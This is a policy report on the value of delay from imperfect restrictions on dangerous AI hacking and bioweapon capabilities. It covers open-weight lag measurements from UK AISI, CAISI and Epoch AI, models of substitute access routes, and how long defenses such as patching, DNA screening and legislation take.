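# The value of delay from imperfect restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities

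## What a leaky restriction is and why delay can be worth something

AI developers and the governments that oversee them sometimes limit who may use an advanced AI system because some of its abilities could help people do serious harm. The two abilities that cause most of the worry are finding and exploiting software flaws, which could help criminals break into a hospital or a power company, and guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. These limits tend to fail sooner or later because a thief copies the model, a rival company builds an equivalent, or another developer publishes one that anybody can download. A *leaky restriction* is a limit on access to a capability that some of the people it targets will get around, immediately or later. Anyone considering one has to judge what the time before it fails is worth.

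Gated access is one example of a leaky restriction. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and opens the risky abilities only to approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* that developers can shape access to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The restriction leaks when an attacker registers under a false name or finds another model with similar skills.

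A developer can also delay the release of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall them. A model whose weights are public is called an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai wrote in its *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". It released the weights on August 28, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

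Chip controls act earlier, by forbidding the export of the advanced processors that companies need to train and run the largest models. Smugglers get some chips through, and a foreign user who cannot buy enough chips to train a model can still download an open-weight one.

Governments also restrict models directly. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

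### The argument in five premises

The case for a restriction that everyone expects to leak goes like this:

1. The capability will spread. People who would misuse it will eventually have it, or something equivalent.
2. The restriction postpones this for some of them.
3. Defenses, institutions or evidence improve in the meantime. Software makers repair flaws, agencies set up screening, or researchers learn how dangerous the capability really is.
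4. The improvement outlasts the restriction, so that it still protects people once the capability is everywhere.
5. The restriction costs less than the harm it avoids.

If all five conditions hold, the restriction is worth imposing even though it will fail. Its *delay value* is the harm it prevents by delaying dangerous actors' access to the capability, minus the losses it causes.

The word "some" in the second premise matters because a restriction doesn't delay everyone equally. An intelligence service with its own models loses no time when an American company restricts access to its models, while a small criminal group may lose months. A restriction's *bound actors* are the people it actually delays. Everyone else has a *substitute*, another route to an equivalent capability, such as theft or a rival's release.

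The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. If the first is false, because controls could completely stop the capability from spreading, a restriction is worth more than the argument implies. If the second is false, the restriction has drawbacks and no benefit. If the third or fourth is false, the restriction still delays the harm, which may be worthwhile but is a much smaller benefit than the argument implies.

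### Why the capability spreads, and the buffer before it does

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains the first premise in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever systems are most advanced at a given time. A government that wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is one level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The number of companies to watch at the frontier stays small because the cost of building the best model keeps rising. But once somebody has built a given model, matching it gets cheaper, so more people can reach a fixed capability every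 year.

Better training algorithms and better hardware both push that cost down, as *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains with the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A latecomer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Running costs fall too. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be handled by a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

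She compares controls on a fixed AI capability to uranium controls in a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could track large stocks of the metal and the few plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The AI controls also become more intrusive and less effective as they age. In her view, chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

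She concludes that society should treat the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer opens when observers can clearly forecast a capability and closes when the capability is widely available. Limited, targeted restrictions lengthen the buffer by making it close later. Toner supports them to that extent, and she values the current practice in which companies keep the newest models private and open equivalents follow after a lag. Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by making it open earlier. For example, researchers can run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Forecasting restricts nobody, so it avoids most of the drawbacks in the fifth premise, but it achieves little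 unless someone acts on the forecast. In 2025 Toner already thought the buffer had opened for models that help novices create known pathogens.

She proposes a broad range of measures for the buffer, many of which involve no AI. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery after a large cyberattack. She describes these proposals as a non-expert's sketch.

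Toner does not promise that this will work. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new misuse threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. Even a single threat might leave too short a buffer. The buffer could also close without warning if someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse by people. She is less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than humans, because humanity's long practice is in adapting to dangerous tools.

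### Who disputes which premise

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) resist the first premise in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want lasting controls that keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), just as governments keep fissile material from them. Governments would track high-end chips, companies would guard their model weights and build safeguards against misuse into their models, and countries would agree never to release the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist's abilities.

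Their reason is that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders must find and fix them all, and operators of critical infrastructure often leave software unpatched for years. An engineered pathogen would spread much faster than anyone could develop a cure. They would let a technology that favors defenders spread widely, but limit one that favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

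Toner takes Hendrycks and colleagues to want indefinite prevention, and most of their paper supports that reading. But they also concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Nor do they try to keep models from the most capable states, since they think no company could secure its weights against them without unacceptable sacrifices. They therefore accept some leakage, and part of their argument is for delay. They differ from Toner on how long the controls should last and how far they should reach. Much of this disagreement depends on whether chips will stay a bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance on benchmarks. That is good evidence about who will lead at the frontier, but it does not settle how much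 computing power a given dangerous capability will need three years after it first appears. On that question, falling costs support Toner's view.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, challenge the second premise most strongly. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that open-weight models and paid online access put publicly available capabilities at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that a restriction can delay access by only those few months, so the urgent work is to build resilience by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own flaws, paying experts to report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

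They compare restriction to a dam, which bears on the fourth premise. A society that relies on restriction depends on one barrier, and a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break it, with greater damage if nobody had prepared. On costs, they warn that a government determined to maintain the restriction would have to go on to license releases and restrict open models, and they cite the US government's failed attempt to control encryption software.

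Kapoor and Narayanan still grant that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued more confidently that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders, so restricting them would be counterproductive. By 2026 they accepted that AI might upset that balance. The value of the few months they estimate also depends on how much defenders can do with them. The dam objection is a strong argument against substituting restriction for resilience, but it has little force against a short restriction that defenders use.

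The third premise, that defenders will use the delay, has its own critics. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, sees this as an opportunity for defense, but points out that access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that it helps only if it reaches those who could not already afford protection. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing infrastructure. Attackers can also respond. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models a bank and an attacker searching the same software for flaws. A head start lets the bank remove some of them, but an attacker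 who expects the repairs hurries, which can make extra spending on defense not worthwhile. This result is theoretical, and how much real attackers hurry is an empirical question.

Advocates of open models mostly dispute the fifth premise, and they disagree among themselves about delay. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with more than 270 signatories, admits that nobody can recall released weights, but opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" because defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. It does not discuss delays of weeks or months. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. A 2026 commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) rejects even temporary limits on access because they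 may slow defenders who need the best models to secure their software.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, opposes any general ban in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), but he calls the lag between closed and open models, which he puts at 6 to 18 months, a "total blessing". He also qualifies the first premise. He roughly estimates that a model of Mythos's size would need about a hundred high-end processors, at some $10,000 a day, which means far fewer people could run it than download it.

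Supporters of restriction recognize its costs. A Lawfare article that favors managed access for defenders, for example, acknowledges that this approach also slows the spread of a model's benefits to everyone else.

### Postponing harm and preventing it

Delaying an attack is different from preventing it, and talk of "buying time" can blur the two. Bernardi and colleagues trace harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone misuses it, the misuse does some initial damage, and wider damage follows. A restriction slows the spread. What they call adaptation acts on the later links and reduces the harm a capability does at a given level of spread. Examples include staff training that stops fraudulent emails from succeeding and plans for restoring service after a break-in. A restriction on its own only delays the later links, but the delay prevents harm if adaptation has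 weakened those links by the time they begin.

A temporary restriction can prevent some attacks and only postpone others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals run software with the same flaw, that engineers repair 100 hospitals a month, and that criminals will attack every unrepaired hospital once, as soon as they get a capable model. With no restriction, they attack all 1,000. With a restriction that holds for six months, engineers working at the same pace repair 600 hospitals first, and the criminals attack the other 400. The restriction has prevented 600 attacks and postponed 400.

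Changing the assumptions one at a time gives different results. If nobody repairs anything, the restriction postpones 1,000 attacks and prevents none. If the engineers needed the restricted model and manage only 50 repairs a month without it, the restriction prevents 300 attacks. If the criminals' next model finds a new flaw in the repaired hospitals, the fourth premise fails, and some or all of the 600 attacks counted as prevented are only postponed.

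Postponing harm has some value even if the harm eventually happens. If a hospital closes in December instead of June, its patients have six more months of care, and someone may find a better defense in that time. When harm recurs, the value of delay depends on the period considered. If criminals extort hospitals every month, starting six months later removes six months of extortion from the next five years, even if nobody repairs anything. Over an unlimited future, though, the same harm only happens later, unless something eventually ends it. An estimate of the value of delay must therefore state the period it covers and count as prevented only the harm that does not return within that period.

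## Measuring how much time a restriction buys

The hospital example assumed that the restriction would hold for six months, but the duration of a real restriction must be estimated. The closest published evidence is the *lag* between closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and open-weight models that can do the same things.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers choose a set of tasks and run many models on them. They note the date when a closed model first reached a given score and the date when an open-weight model first matched it. If a closed model first solved 60% of the tasks in November and no open-weight model did so until May, the lag was six months.

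In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks that covered skills such as exploiting flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 were within reach of someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest 8 typically called for ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best Anthropic and OpenAI models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025,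 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models lagged further behind on a long attack than on short tasks. AISI ran them on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest hacking model even in its own time. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months combines the short tasks with the long attack. AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks the skill for the next step. A skilled human attacker could keep the model on track, so it is safer to plan on the shorter lag against skilled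 attackers.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 the same month with different tasks. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators used item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts models and tasks on one scale. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

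1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's published scale, a model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which again gives a lag of four months. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which gives a lag of six months.

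Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate index for hacking, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

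### Why the measurements differ

The measured lag depends on the rule for "matching". To find the general lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled data and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5% of the time. The average lag under this rule is four months. With the same data, the lag is six months if the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

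The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so a lag calculated from that benchmark alone would be zero. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI suspects in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as its imperfect questions allow. A saturated benchmark makes an open-weight model look level with models that are well ahead of it.

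An average score can also hide the ability that matters most. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but in 41 tasks it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

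Someone judging a restriction should therefore start from the harm, not from a general index. If the worry is that criminals will take over browsers automatically, the relevant date is when an open-weight model can first do that reliably. Kimi K3's one success in ten is already a warning for anyone worried about break-ins to small, badly defended company networks.

The measured lag also depends on which dates and models the researcher counts. For example, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The shorter lag matters for misuse because a criminal can download whichever model is better.

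### Why the lag is not the delay

A lag would exist even if nobody restricted anything, because rivals need time to build a model and misusers need time to obtain one. The restriction causes only the difference. For any group of would-be misusers, if "lag" means the time until the group can use the capability:

delay caused by the restriction = lag with the restriction − lag without it

Suppose that a developer sells a new model only to approved customers, and a criminal group gets an equivalent open-weight model six months later. If the developer had sold the model to everyone, the group would have needed two months to find a way past the filters blocking its requests. The restriction has therefore delayed the group by 6 − 2 = 4 months, and counting the full six months would overstate the delay by half.

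The lag without the restriction depends on what the developer would have done instead. If the developer would have published the weights on the first day, that lag is close to zero, and the restriction accounts for nearly all of the six-month lag. By contrast, Z.ai's short hold on GLM-5.3 delayed people who needed the weights by two weeks at most, no matter how many months the model trailed the best closed ones.

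Anthropic sold access to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to the public but kept their weights private. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured is therefore a rough estimate of how long private weights delay someone who needs a copy of the model, compared with publishing it. It does not measure the delay gained by also limiting who may buy access. Some of the lag may also come from controls on chip exports to China, which apply whether or not an American company restricts a particular model.

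Once a restriction is in place, nobody can observe how long misusers would have taken to get the capability without it, so an analyst has to estimate that lag from other models. For criminals who would have used the developer's own service, the estimate is how long people took to get past the filters on earlier models. For a group that needs its own copy, it is how long open-weight equivalents of publicly sold models took to appear. If those equivalents took five months and an equivalent of the restricted model takes eight, the restriction may have added three months.

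Even that overstates the effect if the restricted model was unusually good, because rivals need longer to match a big jump. Developers tend to restrict such models. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). If rivals take a long time to match it, that could be due to the jump as much as the restriction.

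### Substitutes and how their rates add up

The lag with the restriction depends on how many other routes lead to the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of the question and counts a substitute only if it is adequate for the specific capability. A model that finds flaws well may not be able to break into a network by itself. His routes fall into five groups:

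- **Independent development.** Another company or a state builds its own equivalent. In June 2026 the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.
- **Theft.** Someone steals the weights, or an insider leaks them.
- **Copying through outputs.** A rival distills the restricted model. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a copy of this kind, drawing on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Axios reported. Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that copying explains Kimi K3's weakness at writing attacks. If so, copying passes on some skills better than others, and a copied model is not always an adequate substitute.
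- **Intermediaries.** Somebody with legitimate access resells it, or criminals buy stolen account credentials.
- **Foreign or competitor release.** A developer whom the restriction does not cover sells or publishes an equivalent.

Someone trying several routes at once gets the capability as soon as one of them succeeds. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success, so the expected wait for a route is one divided by its rate. A route with a rate of 0.5 per year succeeds after two years on average. If the routes are independent, their rates add, and the expected wait for the first success is one divided by the total.

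Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group's yearly rates of gaining a capability are 0.2 through independent development, 0.1 through theft, 0.5 through copying, 0.4 through intermediaries and 0.8 through foreign release. The rates add up to 2.0, so the group's expected wait is half a year.

| Route closed | Total rate per year | Expected wait | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6 months | – |
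| Copying through outputs | 1.5 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Foreign release | 1.2 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Copying and foreign release | 0.7 | 17 months | 11 months |

If copying were the group's only route, the group would need two years on average, and closing that route would shut it out. With four other routes open, closing it delays the group by two months. Halving the rate of copying, which is a more realistic aim than ending it, delays the group by less than one month.

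Preventing both copying and foreign release gains 11 months, while preventing only copying gains 2 and preventing only foreign release gains 4. A restriction by one company is therefore worth more when other companies and governments also restrict the capability, and it can be worth very little if a foreign developer is about to publish an equivalent. This means a developer cannot calculate the delay from its own security alone.

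The formula assumes a constant rate, which means that a rival is as likely to succeed in the first week as in the tenth month, even though training a large model takes a minimum amount of time. It also assumes that the routes are independent, and they may not be. If someone publishes a better training method, independent development and foreign release both speed up, and closing one of them gains less time than the table suggests. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out such common shocks.

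Some requirements must all be met, unlike parallel routes, where any one is enough. A group that needs both the weights and enough processors to run them has to wait for whichever comes later. If it must also learn to use the model after getting it, the learning time is added to the wait. Adding the rates at which the group could obtain weights and processors would underestimate the wait, because each requirement can only lengthen it.

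### Where estimates go wrong

Benchmark scores often overstate how capable open-weight models are. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming benchmark. CAISI found that it trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on a well-known public programming benchmark and by 19 on the private one. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. Both would make the true lag longer than the measured one. AISI's tests have a smaller bias in the other direction, because its researchers did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.

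A test score is also weak evidence of when harm begins. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In June 2026 Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was poor and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

The time criminals need to learn to use a new model may have little effect on the delay. If they need three months for any new model, those months follow the date of access both with and without the restriction, so they cancel when one date of misuse is subtracted from the other. But if criminals could practise on weaker models during the restriction, they would be ready sooner when it ended, which would shorten the delay.

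A lag can also change while people rely on it. Someone who read AISI's internal results in late 2025 would have expected Opus 4.5, released that November, to stay ahead for at least six months. V4-Pro matched it on the short tasks after five months, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four. GLM-5.2 had been out for only a month when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat it in the joint tests. A measured lag describes a gap that has already closed, so it cannot show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

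It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills had shortened, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Epoch later estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking, but its tasks and matching rules differed from AISI's, so this figure does not show that the hacking lag had grown again. Comparisons over time are safest within a single evaluator's tests. When a decision cannot wait, it is prudent to plan for a lag at the short end of the range and revise when a stronger open-weight model appears.

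The most serious mistake is to use one average delay for everybody. Suppose a restriction does not delay a state agency, but delays an organized gang by 4 months and a lone amateur by 11. The average delay is 5 months. It would also be 5 months if the restriction delayed only the amateur, by 15 months. If the gang does most of the damage, the second restriction is nearly useless.

A restriction can delay some groups longer than others. Once an open-weight model is out, anyone who can rent computing power can afford to use it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. People who want to run the model on a home computer have to wait longer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that wait at a year or less after the frontier first reaches the same performance. In Commey's illustrative model, sophisticated attackers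 find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. He chose those values to explore the model and did not measure them, but they show how a restriction could delay the people it is meant to protect for longer than their attackers.

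## Measuring how long the defenses take

A four-month delay is worth a good deal if the defense takes three months, and far less if it takes three years. The comparison requires a *lead time* for each defense, which is the time from the decision to start until the people or systems at risk are protected. An analyst can estimate it by listing the steps, finding out how long each one took the last time somebody did it, and noting which steps can overlap. The lead time is the sum of the steps that must happen in sequence, with each group of overlapping steps counted as the length of its longest step.

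### Software

A software repair has six stages. Somebody finds a flaw, confirms that it is real, writes a fix, tests that the fix breaks nothing else and ships it, and then users install it.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model most of these stages as a race between a defender and an attacker. The race runs in weekly rounds. In each round the defender attempts one stage, which succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model in use, so the expected number of weeks for a stage is one divided by that probability. For a defender with Mythos Preview, the estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.31 for writing the fix and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. The expected time from the start of the search to a shipped fix is therefore

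1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks.

The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack. By the same estimates, this takes about 7 weeks with Mythos Preview and about 12 weeks with the older Opus 4.6. If both sides get Mythos Preview on the same day, the attack is ready about three weeks before the fix ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the fix ships a week or two before the attack is ready.

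Users still have to install the fix, and attackers can study it once it ships to work out the flaw. For this stage, Landolt and colleagues use a 2025 figure from the security-testing company Edgescan, which found that software companies took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. They convert this to nine weekly rounds, with an equal share of machines installing the fix in each. The whole process, from the first search to the last installation, then takes about 19 weeks, or four and a half months. That only just fits within the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for open-weight models to catch up.

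The 19 weeks could be wrong in either direction. The probabilities come from a language model playing five security experts, not from timing real repairs. The installation period based on Edgescan's 63-day average is also too short. If an equal share of machines installs the fix each week for nine weeks, the average machine waits four and a half weeks, half of Edgescan's average. Reproducing that average would take 18 weeks of installation and bring the total to about 28 weeks, or six and a half months. On the other hand, Edgescan measures from when it detects a flaw, so its 63 days may include some of the time that the 19-week estimate counts separately for fixing and testing.

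In Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026), software companies take an average of 53 days to fix a flaw, the fastest of 14 industries, and construction companies take 123, the slowest. The report's chart appears to put medical organizations at about 57 days, energy and utilities at 79, and manufacturing at 81. These averages can include only the flaws that companies eventually fix, and at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 37% of the flaws found in a year stay open.

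Cobalt's *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* reports that 94% of healthcare organizations fix critical findings within two weeks in the systems that matter most to the business, and that the backlog builds up in less urgent systems. Counting only the most important systems would make a month of delay look sufficient when it may not be, because an intruder can often start from a neglected machine and work inward.

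Repair times for utilities are less certain. ITPro's *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk* cites research by the security company Black Duck in which medium-sized utility sites took 876 days on average to close critical flaws, eleven times Edgescan's apparent figure. The two companies sampled different customers and different flaws, so neither number is reliable on its own. The security company Tenable found energy and utilities among the slowest sectors to repair one Cisco flaw that spies were already exploiting. US federal agencies had seven days to fix it. Industrial equipment can take even longer, because operators often have to stop the plant to update it. If a plant stops once a year, a fix released at a random time waits six months on average, and up to a year.

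The best data on the installation stage cover flaws that attackers are already using, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists in a public catalog. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyzed more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys, counting each affected system separately. He found that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after a flaw entered the catalog, and about 9% had no prospect of closing soon.

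Planners can summarize such data as a *deployment rate*, μ, the yearly rate at which protection reaches the systems or people at risk. If the rate is constant, the share still exposed after t years is e^(−μt). Hospitals fixed half of their serious flaws in eight months, so their μ is about 1.0, and they would fix about 41% during a six-month restriction. In Qualys's data, 35% of flaws were still open after 28 days, so μ is about 14. At that rate, less than 1% would remain open after five months, but the actual share levels off at about 9%. The rate falls once the easy repairs are done, so a μ taken from the first month makes a long restriction look more useful than it is.

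### Biology

Besides DNA screening and stockpiles, Toner suggests investing in vaccines and disease monitoring. She doesn't say how long any of these defenses would take, but recent American policy and the COVID-19 pandemic provide dates for all four.

Screening DNA orders is technically quick. A synthesis firm compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is, and many large firms have done this voluntarily since 2009. Getting every firm to do it takes longer. President Biden's executive order on AI called for a screening framework in October 2023, and the White House published the framework in April 2024. From late April 2025, 18 months after the order, researchers with federal funding had to buy from firms that screen. Days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Even if fully implemented, the original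 framework would not have covered buyers who spend no federal money.

How quickly a government can build a stockpile depends partly on how quickly factories can produce the supplies. In March 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would buy 500 million N95 respirators for the national stockpile over 18 months. A government that orders before an emergency competes with fewer buyers, but it still has to find the money, sign contracts and wait for delivery.

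COVID-19 vaccines show the value of measuring each stage separately. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna gave its first trial volunteer a dose nine weeks later, on March 16. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, 37 weeks after that. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021, after another 25 weeks. Design took about 65 of the 500 days, so an AI that designed the vaccine overnight would have saved about an eighth of the time. The process was also unusually fast, since governments paid for doses before the trials had finished.

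Vaccine development also cannot start until someone has identified the pathogen. If a restriction delays an attack with an unknown virus by six months, developers cannot spend those months on a vaccine against it, but they can prepare factories, arrange trial networks and work on vaccines that cover whole families of viruses. This kind of preparation is needed to meet the target that the G7 countries adopted in 2021 of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat.

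Setting up disease monitoring took about as long as the screening rule. In September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national program to test wastewater. It added the program's data to the public COVID-19 tracker 17 months later, in February 2022.

These defenses have different deadlines. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between measures that make a harmful attempt harder, measures that stop it from succeeding, and measures that limit the damage afterward. DNA screening makes the attempt harder, so it has to work before the first misuser places an order. Vaccine production limits the damage, and it can still save lives if it starts late.

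### Laws and agencies

Some defenses need a law or a new public body, which adds stages. Legislators agree on a text and pass it, an agency hires staff and writes detailed rules, companies comply, and somebody checks that they have.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan American proposal, shows how long the stages after passage can take. It would set safety requirements for the most advanced AI models and let government evaluators test them. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest bill of its kind but say its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. By AISI's measurements, open-weight models would match the best closed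 models of January 2027 between May and August 2027, 11 to 14 months before most of the law took effect.

The time before passage is harder to predict. Representative Lori Trahan helped release a bipartisan draft on June 4, 2026, and said it might change, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on November 19 and were still asking experts for comments on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Six months after the June draft, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

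States have moved faster with narrower laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's governor signed its law in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The three-month gap was possible because the law mostly requires large developers to publish and report information, which they can do without waiting for a regulator to develop a test.

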